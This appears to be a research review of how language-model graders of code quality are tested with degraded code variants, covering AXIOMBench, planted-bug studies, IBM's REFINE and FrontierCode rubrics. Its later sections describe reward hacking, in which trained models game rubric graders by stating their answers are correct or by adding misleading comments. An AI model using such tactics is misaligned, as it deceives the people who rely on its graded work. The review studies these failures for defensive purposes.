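|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Shorten a loop to a comprehension |
| 4 | 10 | Put unexplained numbers in the code |
| 3 | 9 | Copy helper functions into their callers |
| 2 | 11 | Introduce an off-by-one error |
| 1 | 10 | Remove the condition that ends a recursion |

To make a program with a target score of 3, AXIOM picks a random number of steps and gives each step a ceiling between 3 and 5, with at least one ceiling of exactly 3. It then picks a random rule for each step. In the pricing module, the steps might rename the variables in `subtotal` to single letters (ceiling 4) and copy the body of `percent_of` into both of its callers (ceiling 3). AXIOM abandons the attempt if a rule doesn't fit the program. The unit tests run once, after the last step. A program with a target of 3 or 4 must pass all of them, and one with a target of 1 or 2 must fail at least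 one.

A program's target is the lowest ceiling among its defects, so another defect lowers the target only if its ceiling is lower still. For example, a program whose only defect is one unexplained number has a target of 4, and so does a program that also has unreachable code and meaningless names.

Programs with a score of 0 come from a different procedure, which pairs a program with the description of an unrelated task. The program may be well written, so a grader that gives it a 0 has detected that it solves the wrong problem, which has little to do with code quality.

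The tasks come from four existing programming benchmarks, with up to 100 from each. The procedure generated many programs, and Wang and colleagues selected a set that differed from one another as much as possible. A programmer then checked the scores of all 1,962 programs, which average 58 lines.

### What the graders scored

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as a grader, each with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. ICE-Score sends the model a single prompt with fixed evaluation steps. CodeJudge has the model list the program's faults before scoring it. CodeVisionary lets the model gather evidence with tools, for example by running the program, and then has several model judges discuss the score. All three used AXIOM's definitions of the six scores. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested CodeBLEU, ChrF++ and edit similarity, which measure how similar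 the code is to the reference implementation.

Some of the results use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no verdicts match the truth. Suppose the question is whether a working program is clean. Let $a$ be the number of clean programs that the grader calls clean, $b$ the clean ones that it calls degraded, $c$ the degraded ones that it calls clean, and $d$ the degraded ones that it calls degraded. Then

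$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't reward always choosing the more common answer. With 100 clean and 200 degraded programs, roughly the proportions in AXIOMBench, a grader that calls everything degraded is right two thirds of the time without detecting anything. A grader that labels as clean 40 of the clean programs and 60 of the degraded ones has an MCC of 0.10.

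| Question | Language-model graders | Similarity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program address the task at all? | Mostly above 0.75 | Below 0.51 |
| Does it work? | 0.35–0.40 for ICE-Score, higher for CodeVisionary | Lower |
| If it works, is it clean? | 0.05–0.15 | 0.25–0.33 |
| Does it need a large repair or a small one? | At most 0.10 | At most 0.10 |

The language models were good at rejecting irrelevant programs, with one exception at 0.46, and moderately good at recognising bugs. On clean and degraded working code, they did worse than formulas that only compare text and structure.

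The other results compare the full scores with the human-checked ones and leave out the irrelevant programs. Rank correlation shows whether a grader puts the programs in the right order. Krippendorff's alpha measures absolute agreement, or whether the grader gives the programs the right scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Grader | Rank correlation | Absolute agreement | Mean score |
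|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked scores | – | – | 2.94 |
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| ICE-Score, Gemini | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| CodeJudge, DeepSeek | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| CodeJudge, Gemini | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.39 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| CodeVisionary, Gemini | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.81 |

The language models ranked programs much better than CodeBLEU did, but this is weak evidence that they can judge quality, because the programs at two of the five remaining score levels contain bugs. A grader that perfectly separated working programs from broken ones, and measured nothing else, would have a rank correlation of about 0.87.

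Every language-model grader was too harsh, by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to look for faults, but didn't test this. In a seeded-defect test, the grader is equally harsh on the reference and the variant, so harshness alone matters little unless both scores fall to the bottom of the scale.

Wang and colleagues also ran each grader five times with Gemini-2.5-Flash on one group of tasks. Agreement between the runs was 0.87 for ICE-Score, 0.74 for CodeJudge and 0.52 for CodeVisionary. The rank correlation with the human-checked scores barely changed from run to run, because the fluctuations averaged out over many programs. Comparing a single reference with its variant lacks that averaging, so a tool-using grader like CodeVisionary needs several runs on each version.

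### Does the low MCC mean that graders miss the defects?

AXIOMBench is harder for a grader than a seeded-defect test. A grader passes a seeded-defect test if it scores the variant lower than the reference it was made from. For the quality question in AXIOMBench, the grader has to give clean programs a 5 and degraded ones less, across hundreds of unrelated tasks.

A grader that is always one point too harsh would give clean programs a 4, programs with small quality flaws a 3 and programs with large ones a 2. In a seeded-defect test, it would mark down every degraded variant. But if only a 5 counts as "clean", which seems to be how Wang and colleagues counted, it would get no credit. Harshness can also lower the score of a less extreme grader. One that awards a 5 to 10 of 100 clean programs and 6 of 200 degraded ones has an MCC of 0.15 and a $d'$ of 0.60. With the same $d'$ and a more generous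 threshold, it could award a 5 to 62 clean programs and 76 degraded ones, which would raise its MCC to 0.23.

Harsh grading distorts the results even more on the question of large versus small repairs. That question groups scores 1 and 3 (large repairs) against 2 and 4 (small repairs), so any one-point error turns a right answer into a wrong one. A low MCC on this question is therefore poor evidence that the models can't judge severity.

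The similarity measures had two advantages over the language models. First, Wang and colleagues rescaled the measures' scores to fill the range from 0 to 5, which kept them from being too harsh, but left the language models' scores unchanged. Second, the measures used the reference implementation, which developers rarely have when they need a grade. The variants are derived from that reference, and AXIOM collects two clean programs for each task, normally the reference itself and one rewritten version. If references make up half of the clean programs in the final benchmark, a grader that only checked whether a program was identical to its reference would have an MCC of 0.63, about twice that of the best similarity measure.

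The labels don't favour either side as clearly. The annotator knew which rules the model had applied to each program, while the graders saw only the resulting code and could reasonably find an unexplained number acceptable. The annotator also had a quality report written by DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models under test. Any influence from that report would have brought the labels closer to DeepSeek's own judgments, so it can't explain DeepSeek's low result.

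Both models date from 2025. Newer ones might do better, but a rerun should also count results differently. Every degraded program in AXIOMBench was made from a clean one, so an experimenter could score both and count how often the degraded version scores lower. The rewrites with a ceiling of 5 could serve as neutral variants.

### Other evidence on degraded code that still works

Language models give code much lower scores when the degradation is extreme. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) presents a tool that cleans up obfuscated JavaScript, which is code made unreadable on purpose, often to hide malware. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the readability of 60 programs before and after the clean-up. Their averages were between 1.02 and 1.81 out of 10 for the obfuscated versions and between 6.21 and 7.83 for the cleaned ones. But obfuscated code looks nothing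 like ordinary careless work, and a grader that marked down any unusual-looking code would have produced much the same gap of five points or more.

*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) presents 500 pairs of original and degraded programs that look well suited to testing graders. The originals come from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two sets of short programming problems. A language model, supervised by humans, rewrote them to be more complex, more redundant and harder to read, with tangled control flow. The prompt asked for code that produced the same output but that other developers would find nearly impossible to maintain.

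In one example, the original is a short function that adds up a cost wherever two neighbouring characters in a string differ. The degraded version spreads this over a class with several methods and adds a module-level dictionary with a "mode" setting. The dictionary is a good example of harmful shared state, because the function returns 0 for every input if any other code changes that setting. The prompt had forbidden extra comments, but the degraded version also has an exception handler with the comment "This path is unreachable but adds to the mystery", which gives the flaw away.

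However, the models had to repair these programs, not grade them. The pairs come from a tournament called Squid Game, in which models are eliminated round by round. In this round, each model had to rewrite the degraded code into a cleaner version, and a single failed test eliminated the model. The tests covered the program's output, its syntax and its similarity to the original solution. On average, 18.25 models entered the round and 12.05 survived. Survival shows that a model could repair the code without breaking it. Because the task was to improve the code, survival doesn't show that the model would have given the degraded version a low score. An experimenter could reuse the pairs for a grading test, but they cover only one, very high level of severity, and the experimenter would have to write neutral variants.

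Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) report more relevant scores in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*. For each of 456 Java methods, they gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the code, signature, documentation and opening lines of a test. The models scored each part and the whole from 0 to 1. Most of the faults the researchers planted were contradictions and bugs, but in one kind of variant they only removed the documentation's description of the method and its return value, which makes the code harder to maintain without changing what it does.

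All seven models correctly marked down the documentation. Its average score fell by 0.30 to 0.46, depending on the model, while the score for the method's code changed by less than 0.02. The overall score fell by 0.11 to 0.16. Most of these models are newer than the two that Wang and colleagues tested, and the result is clearly better. But this was also a very easy case, because the prompt asked for a separate documentation score and the text was plainly missing. Such a prompt has no separate score for a duplicated helper or a shared dictionary.

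### Planted bugs

The evidence on planted bugs is much stronger. A bug makes a program wrong, not just harder to maintain, so these experiments can't establish that a model grades quality well. They do show how models' scores respond to exactly known changes in the code.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) started with 134 C, C++ and Java programs that a programming contest had accepted. They made copies with one planted bug each, and harmless control copies with an added comment or with `i++` changed to `++i` in a loop header, where the two are equivalent. Four models then read the problem statement and the code and estimated the probability that the contest would accept the program. A copy counted as marked down if its estimate was more than 0.05 below the original program's.

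| Model | Copies with a bug marked down | Harmless copies marked down |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) |

The totals differ because Amin and colleagues left out copies of any program whose original the model had scored below 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 75 of the 134 accepted programs below 0.5. Nobody ran the altered programs, and 35 of the 348 planted changes are in conditions that valid input may never reach, so some of the missed bugs may be harmless and the true hit rates could be somewhat higher.

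The same models also scored 517 real contest submissions. DeepSeek V4 Flash was by far the best at ranking them, scoring an accepted program above a rejected one 92% of the time. Yet it was no better than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 at separating planted bugs from harmless edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked submissions about equally well, but Claude was clearly better at detecting planted bugs. A model's success at scoring unrelated programs, which AXIOMBench measures, therefore does not reliably predict whether its score will fall when a particular program gets worse.

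Detection also depends on where the fault is. Ulfat and colleagues put a false statement in the documentation of some variants and a bug in the code of others. With each model's false-alarm rate subtracted, the models detected between 55% and 77% of the documentation faults but only 14% to 43% of the code faults. Both kinds of fault make the documentation and the code contradict each other, so a model that compared them carefully should detect both kinds about equally often. The models seem to check the English more closely than the code.

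Misleading comments could affect quality graders too. Suppose the shared-state variant of the pricing module keeps a comment saying that `discount` depends only on the amount and the customer's membership. A grader that relies on the comment may be less likely to notice the shared dictionary. An experimenter can test for this by grading each variant and the reference twice, once with the original comments and once with all comments removed.

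### Does the kind or severity of the defect matter?

Amin and colleagues ordered their planted bugs by how easy they are to notice, and the graders lowered their scores more for the most obvious bug than for the subtlest. The subtlest bug stops a variable from holding large numbers, so the program fails only when a value exceeds about two billion. It lowered the scores Gemini 2.5 Pro gave by 0.22 on average and the other models' scores by 0.40 to 0.45. The most obvious bug changes an addition to a subtraction, which lowered scores by 0.67 to 0.87. The harmless edits lowered them by less than 0.10.

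Ulfat and colleagues used three levels. A heavy fault contradicts the documentation openly, a normal one appears only for certain inputs, and a subtle one affects a rare case. They planted contradictions at each level and recorded how many the models reported:

| Model | Heavy | Normal | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92% | 83% | 80% |
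| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 32% |

GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on heavy faults but far worse on subtle ones. A test with only severe defects would not have shown this difference. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the smaller Claude models partly because it often noticed the contradiction but blamed only the documentation, which the strict scoring rule counted as a miss.

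The quality scores changed less with severity than the reports did. The average overall score was 0.15 to 0.25 lower for heavy documentation faults than for subtle ones, but only 0.05 to 0.12 lower for heavy code bugs than for subtle ones. A grader that scores in whole points out of ten could easily give the same score to code with a subtle bug and code with a heavy one.

Models often use fewer values than their scale allows. In the main test on contest submissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10 different probabilities and rated 181 of the 517 submissions at exactly 1.00. This rounding can hide a mild defect, because the added evidence against the program may be too weak to move the score to the next value the model uses. If many references and their mildly degraded variants all receive the top score, asking the model to choose between the two versions may reveal a preference that the scores don't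 show.

Much less is known about how graders respond to the severity of design defects. Obfuscation lowers readability scores by five points or more, and AXIOMBench's milder changes barely separate clean from degraded programs, but the two experiments used different models, prompts and scales. Nobody has yet tested one design defect at increasing strength, such as a helper function copied once, three times and ten times. It is also unclear whether graders would respond to how much harm a defect does or to how visible it is. Both bug experiments define severity mainly by how easy the fault is to notice, while a maintainer cares more about how much trouble it will cause.

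The kind of design defect probably matters as well, but AXIOMBench can't show how much, because Wang and colleagues report their results by score level, not by rule, and many of their programs contain several defects. An overall hit rate can also hide large differences between kinds of defect. Suppose a test has 80 variants with meaningless names and 20 with shared state. If a grader marks down 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, its overall hit rate is still 78%. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which planted errors in diagrams of a program's classes, warns of this effect and recommends keeping easy errors as a basic check and reporting the results for each kind separately.

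### Does it help to see the whole repository?

For some defects, no grader can succeed without more context. Suppose `percent_of` is in one file and its copy, `tax_on`, is in another. The copy is a good function on its own, and a grader given only that file would receive the same input if `percent_of` had never existed. Its hit rate therefore can't exceed its false-alarm rate, however capable the model is. With the shared dictionary, a grader can see the dependency within the pricing module, but it would need the basket page's code to see that another customer's discount can already appear on that page.

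AXIOMBench provides little evidence about such defects because its programs are short and mostly self-contained, whereas a typical planted smell in SmellBench spans about four files.

More context doesn't guarantee detection, though. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave code-review agents the full repository for 584 proposed changes, each with a known, real bug. The best agents found only about a third of the bugs, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The published figures don't include results for the same agents with less of the code, so we can't tell how much the repository helped.

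Amin and colleagues made such a comparison with a different kind of context. In an earlier run, their models received only an identifier for each contest problem, not its text. Supplying the text greatly improved every model's ranking of submissions. GPT-5.2's chance of scoring an accepted program above a rejected one rose by almost 30 percentage points, although the two runs also used different excerpts from the participants' conversations with AI tools. With the problem text held constant, adding the newer excerpts helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no clear difference to the other two models. Information that defines what the program should do seems to help more than extra material in general.

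For a quality grader, the closest equivalent would be information about how the program is likely to change. A reviewer who knows that the tax rate changes every year has a stronger reason to object to a copied tax formula.

### Does a more specific rubric help?

The graders in AXIOMBench had a definition of each score but no list of defects to look for. Wang and colleagues think that, without such a list, models tend to flag superficial problems such as missing comments. The experiments with trading code support this, since DeepSeek V4 Flash found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms when the prompt listed what to look for. Those flaws were methodological, however, and design defects can be harder to describe in a sentence.

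Written design rules offer a closer comparison. Some software teams record their main design choices, for example that all database access must go through one module. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested whether models could find violations of such decisions in 109 open-source projects. The best models were right more than 90% of the time. They did well when the decision was explicit and visible in the code, but struggled when it involved several modules or depended on unwritten intentions. The violations weren't planted, however, and accuracy is a weak measure here because if 90% of the decisions had been followed, a model that never reported a violation would also have been right 90% of the time.

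A very specific rubric changes what the test measures. If the prompt asks whether any function reads data that another function must set first, a good model will probably find the shared dictionary in the pricing module. That shows it can find a defect when told what to look for. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which defects a program contains, so a fair test would settle the rubric before degrading the code and include defects that the rubric doesn't name.

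## How have makers of graders used degraded solutions to choose and tune them?

Degraded solutions can help a company choose the model, prompt and scale for a language-model grader, or write the criteria for a rubric, before anyone relies on the scores. IBM used them to choose among language-model graders for COBOL, an old programming language that many large companies still depend on. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used them to find gaps in the rubrics of its benchmark FrontierCode.

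### IBM's REFINE

REFINE, the method in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, creates three outputs of decreasing quality for each example and checks whether a grader ranks them in that order. IBM applied it to three COBOL tasks and used a different way of producing the worse outputs for each task.

For translation into Java, three Llama 3 models of decreasing size each wrote a version. For summaries of COBOL programs, a large model wrote a good summary, and a decoder called DeQrease copied the first 70% or 40% of it and had a smaller model continue. At each step, DeQrease takes the eight most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and shifts probability towards the less likely ones. The result stays fairly fluent but drifts off topic. For example, one medium-quality summary of a graph program starts correctly and ends with general remarks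 about COBOL. For writing COBOL from instructions, the first version was real company code. A model made the second version by adding two errors, such as `PERFROM` for `PERFORM`, and the third by then changing half the names.

Many of these changes break the program or make the summary false, and IBM's grading prompts are mainly about correctness. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about maintainability, but the same procedure would work with defects that don't change the program's behaviour.

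REFINE's alignment score is the share of pairs that the grader puts strictly in the intended order. If $o_1,\dots,o_k$ are the outputs for one example, from best to worst, and $s(o)$ is the grader's score for an output, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{u<v}\mathbb{1}\left[s(o_u) > s(o_v)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average of $\alpha$ over all examples.

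Suppose a grader gives the three outputs 6, 6 and 3 out of 7. It ranks the first two above the third but ties them with each other, so $\alpha$ is 2/3. Scores of 5, 6 and 3 also give 2/3, even though they rank the worse of the first two outputs higher. Because the inequality is strict, a grader that gives every output the same score has an $\alpha$ of 0. Random scores without ties average 0.5, so an alignment score of 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance. REFINE has no neutral variants, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate.

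### What REFINE found

IBM tested 12 grader configurations, made up of six models with two prompts each. All of them scored outputs from 1 to 7.

| Task | How IBM lowered the quality | Examples before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise COBOL, first round | DeQrease, large steps | 285 | 147 |
| Summarise COBOL, second round | DeQrease, smaller steps | 285 | 138 |
| Translate COBOL to Java | Weaker models | 241 | 174 |
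| Write COBOL from instructions | Injected errors | 300 | 234 |

In some tasks, REFINE helped IBM move from configurations with alignment scores below 0.7 to ones above 0.9. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder 33B, which specialises in code, did well on code written from instructions but unexpectedly badly on summaries and translations, so its general coding ability would have been a poor reason to choose it for those two tasks.

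The test was better at eliminating bad graders than at finding the best one. On summaries, it ruled out four configurations and left eight with similar scores. IBM took the top three into a second round, in which DeQrease copied 80% and 60% of the good summary, so the degraded versions were closer to the original. All three scored lower than before, and their scores were still close together. IBM then studied their mistakes and rewrote the prompt, and two of the three improved.

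### A filter that can remove the hardest defects

Before testing the candidates, IBM filtered the examples with other language-model judges. One judge scored how well each output matched its input, and another scored how well the input matched the output. IBM averaged the two scores and kept an example only if no worse output had a higher average than a better one. This removed 48% of the examples in the first round of summaries.

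Some filtering is reasonable because a small model sometimes translates a program as well as a larger one, which makes the intended order wrong. But the judges may also fail to order an example because its defect is hard to see, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a test contains 100 pairs with bad names and 100 with hidden shared state, and in every pair the degraded version really is worse. The filtering judge orders 95 of the first kind correctly but only guesses on the second, and gets 50 right. The filter keeps 145 pairs, and the proportion with shared state falls from a half to about a third. Two candidates then take the test:

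| Candidate | Correct on all 200 pairs | Correct on the 145 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt as the filter | 72.5% | 100% |
| Different grader, right on 90% of each kind | 90% | 90% |

The filtered test picks the worse grader, because the filter has removed every pair that this grader gets wrong.

IBM's filter averaged two judgments and used a finer scale than the 12 candidates did, so none of them copied it exactly, but the overlap was considerable. Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium, which were both filtering judges for the summaries, were among the top three candidates. Llama 3 405B had also written the good summaries, so a preference for its own style could have helped it rank them first.

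The second round is even more circular. The rewritten prompt for the candidates repeats the list of deductions from the filter's prompt almost word for word, with "5 points" changed to "5%" and the starting score changed from 100 to 7.0. The new prompt may be better, but it also makes a candidate behave more like the judge that selected the examples. It also allows decimals, which makes ties rarer and can raise the alignment score even if the grader's judgment hasn't improved.

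The filter also accepts ties, while the alignment score counts them as failures. If the filtering judges give all three outputs the same score, the example stays in the test, and a candidate that agrees with them gets 0 for it.

It would be better to have a person review the examples that such a filter rejects. The reviewer should remove an example if the supposedly worse output isn't actually worse, and otherwise keep it, because it is probably one of the most useful in the test. For the translations, this would mean reading 67 sets of three programs, which would take a few days at most.

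### FrontierCode's deliberately bad solutions

Cognition had a different problem, because each FrontierCode task has its own rubric. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The rubrics are supposed to show whether a maintainer would merge an AI agent's code into the project. FrontierCode was motivated partly by a finding from METR, a research organisation, that maintainers would often reject code that passes a benchmark's tests.

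To check a rubric, its author writes several solutions for it to grade:

| What the author writes | What should happen | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A lazy or deliberately wrong solution that tries to pass | The rubric rejects it | Missing or weak criteria |
| A valid solution unlike the reference | The rubric accepts it | Criteria that are too rigid |
| Four solutions aimed at different scores from 0 to 100% | The scores spread out as intended | A scale that can't separate good work from mediocre work |

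The lazy solution serves as a degraded variant, and the valid alternative as a neutral one. Cognition uses "false positive" for a bad solution that the rubric accepts, which in a seeded-defect test is a missed defect. Its "false negative" is a good solution that the rubric rejects, which corresponds to a false alarm.

In addition to the author's own search for gaps, Cognition asks Devin for new ways to cheat the rubric, and an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task. For a random sample of tasks, researchers write their own solutions to check that the grading is fair. These checks matter because the author knows the rubric and can make a solution score 50% by leaving out half the criteria by weight. That shows that the rubric can give 50%, but not that the solution deserves it. Once the author has repaired a rubric to reject a particular lazy solution, it can no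 longer be used to test how well the rubric handles others.

### Blockers and non-blockers

Each criterion in a FrontierCode rubric is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, which affects quality but wouldn't stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model's result on each task is the average of five attempts.

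Suppose a task asks for a gift-wrapping fee in the pricing module. The blockers require that the tests pass (weight 4) and that no other file changes (weight 2). The non-blockers require that the new code reuses `percent_of` (weight 3) and follows the module's naming style (weight 1). A solution that copies the rounding formula instead of reusing `percent_of`, but does everything else right, scores 0.7. A solution that reuses `percent_of` but also tidies an unrelated file scores 0 because it fails a blocker. Duplicating the formula lowers the score by 0.3 here. It would lower the score to 0 if the author had made reuse a blocker, and would have no effect if the author hadn't thought to include reuse.

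Some blockers concern design rather than behaviour. In one task, the agent has to route all warnings in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which currently writes to standard error. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same, but if a developer later sends warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The agent introduced this behaviour-preserving defect without anyone planting it, and the maintainer's rubric rejects the solution because the maintainer wrote a criterion for this defect.

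### The 81% figure

Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors but describe it in two ways. In one place they report an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro's. In another they report 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, a count that would also include good solutions the grader rejects.

Suppose the older benchmark accepts 30 of 100 wrong solutions and rejects 10 of 100 correct ones. On the first reading, FrontierCode would accept about 6 of the wrong solutions but could reject any number of the correct ones. On the second, it would make about 8 errors in total, instead of 40.

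The measurement comes from agent trajectories, the records of what AI agents did while attempting the tasks. Its strength is that it tests the rubrics on natural solutions and not only on ones that task authors invented. But it depends on a reliable independent judgment of whether each solution was correct, and Lu and colleagues don't explain where that came from. SWE-Bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to beat, since OpenAI's audit judged about 30% of its public tasks to be broken. Misclassification concerns only whether a solution passes, so the 81% doesn't show how accurately the non-blockers measure quality.

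The four calibration solutions for each task could provide that evidence. Across 150 tasks, there are 600 programs, each with an intended quality level. If blind reviewers ranked each set of four and Cognition published how often the rubrics' rankings matched theirs, readers could judge the quality scores directly.

### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The largest change in approach is a group of criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements the agent should infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug and related code has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. In the degraded pricing module, an agent that corrected the rounding in `percent_of` but not in its copy, `tax_on`, would fail such a criterion.

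Cognition also audited the reference solutions more strictly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project originally accepted, up from 60% in version 1.0. The audits often revealed edge cases the original change had missed, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the accepted code. These flaws are a strong reason to check an accepted solution before degrading it.

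### Learning the planted defects

Reusing a test makes its results less informative, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 12 graders each order 80% of pairs correctly in the long run, and a developer tests them on 147 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best of the 12 will get about 85% right on average, by luck. On a new set of pairs, that grader will score about 80%. If the developer then revises prompts to fix the mistakes on the original 147 pairs, the score on those pairs will rise further, but some of the increase won't carry over to new pairs.

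In the older field of learned bug detection, the gap between results on planted bugs and results on real ones has been large. Researchers had few real bugs to work with, so they planted bugs in correct programs and used them for both training and testing. According to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), detectors that scored above 90% on planted bugs did far worse on real repositories, where fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct.

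Part of that fall occurs because bugs are rare in real repositories, so a larger share of any detector's warnings are false. The kind of bug also mattered, since the detectors improved when the researchers trained them on planted bugs and then on real ones.

A high score on one collection of planted defects doesn't guarantee a high score even on another. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), bug predictors had more trouble with bugs from a new tool, BugFarm, than with bugs from other tools, whether the predictors had learned from real or planted bugs.

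### When code is optimised against the grader

A grader can also stop being useful because the code it grades changes. Suppose a company trains a coding model to score well on a grader that penalises matching text and functions with a complexity above 10. The model could avoid the first penalty by reusing existing helpers, or by rewriting each copy until a clone detector no longer matches it, as in the whole-number version of `tax_on`. It could avoid the second by dividing a long function sensibly, or by cutting it in half and passing values between the halves through a module-level dictionary. The good and bad solutions both avoid the penalties, so training will favour whichever the model finds more easily.

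*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in a simple equation:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

The bias is whatever the grader rewards other than quality, such as length or confident claims. Training raises the score, which is a problem when the increase comes from the bias while true quality stays level or falls.

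The clearest evidence comes from medicine and science, not code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote several answers, a grader scored them against a rubric, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Three stronger models from different companies later compared answers from before and after training.

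The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Incomplete rubrics contributed more to these declines than grading mistakes did, since the training grader in this experiment agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out.

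A code-quality rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because it's much easier to require documentation, tests and input checks than to list all the ways a program can become bloated or tangled. In the closest result for code, Orlanski and colleagues found that a stricter prompt lowered erosion but didn't make the programs measurably easier to extend. However, training influences a model far more strongly than a prompt does.

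Graders that accept an author's claims are especially easy to exploit. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to state that their answers were correct, and the judge gave them credit for it. When a judge regraded answers from training with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In code, the equivalent would be a comment such as "reuses the shared rounding helper" above a function that doesn't call that helper.

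### Holding defects back

One safeguard is to keep some kinds of defect out of the tuning process. A developer could tune a grader's prompt on duplicated code and bad names, then test it once on shared state. If the hit rate on shared state has also risen, and the false-alarm rate hasn't, the grader has probably improved in general. If the hit rate has risen only for duplicated code and bad names, the grader has just learned to catch the kinds of defect it was tuned on.

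The held-out defect must be of a different kind from those used for tuning. Tuning on exact clones and testing on renamed ones would show little, because the two are so similar. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They hid a random selection of criteria from the grader's score at each training step, so that a model couldn't rely on any one criterion. But if three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, that requirement is fully hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding the three as a group solves this.

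Yang and colleagues found that hiding criteria reduced the drop in quality but didn't prevent it. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on science questions and had a stronger judge score its answers to other questions. When they trained with the full rubric, the judge's score peaked early and then fell by 21.5 points. It fell by 18.0 points when they hid about 30% of the criteria at each step, and by 16.4 when they hid about half. The benefit was smaller for medicine, averaging one or two points late in training, and the smallest model gained nothing there with half the criteria hidden. The model is still eventually trained against every criterion, so this method is weaker than withholding some criteria throughout training.

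Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates this with an adversarial search for weaknesses. FrontierCode's lazy solutions serve a similar purpose but are written by hand. Repairing the rubric can be combined with hiding criteria, which makes any remaining gaps harder to exploit.

### Fresh references

Testing on new programs shows whether a high score depends on the old ones. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so they don't leak into training data, and version 1.1 gave a 0 to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up the solution. Version 2.0 then provided a new test for models that had already scored well.

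| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

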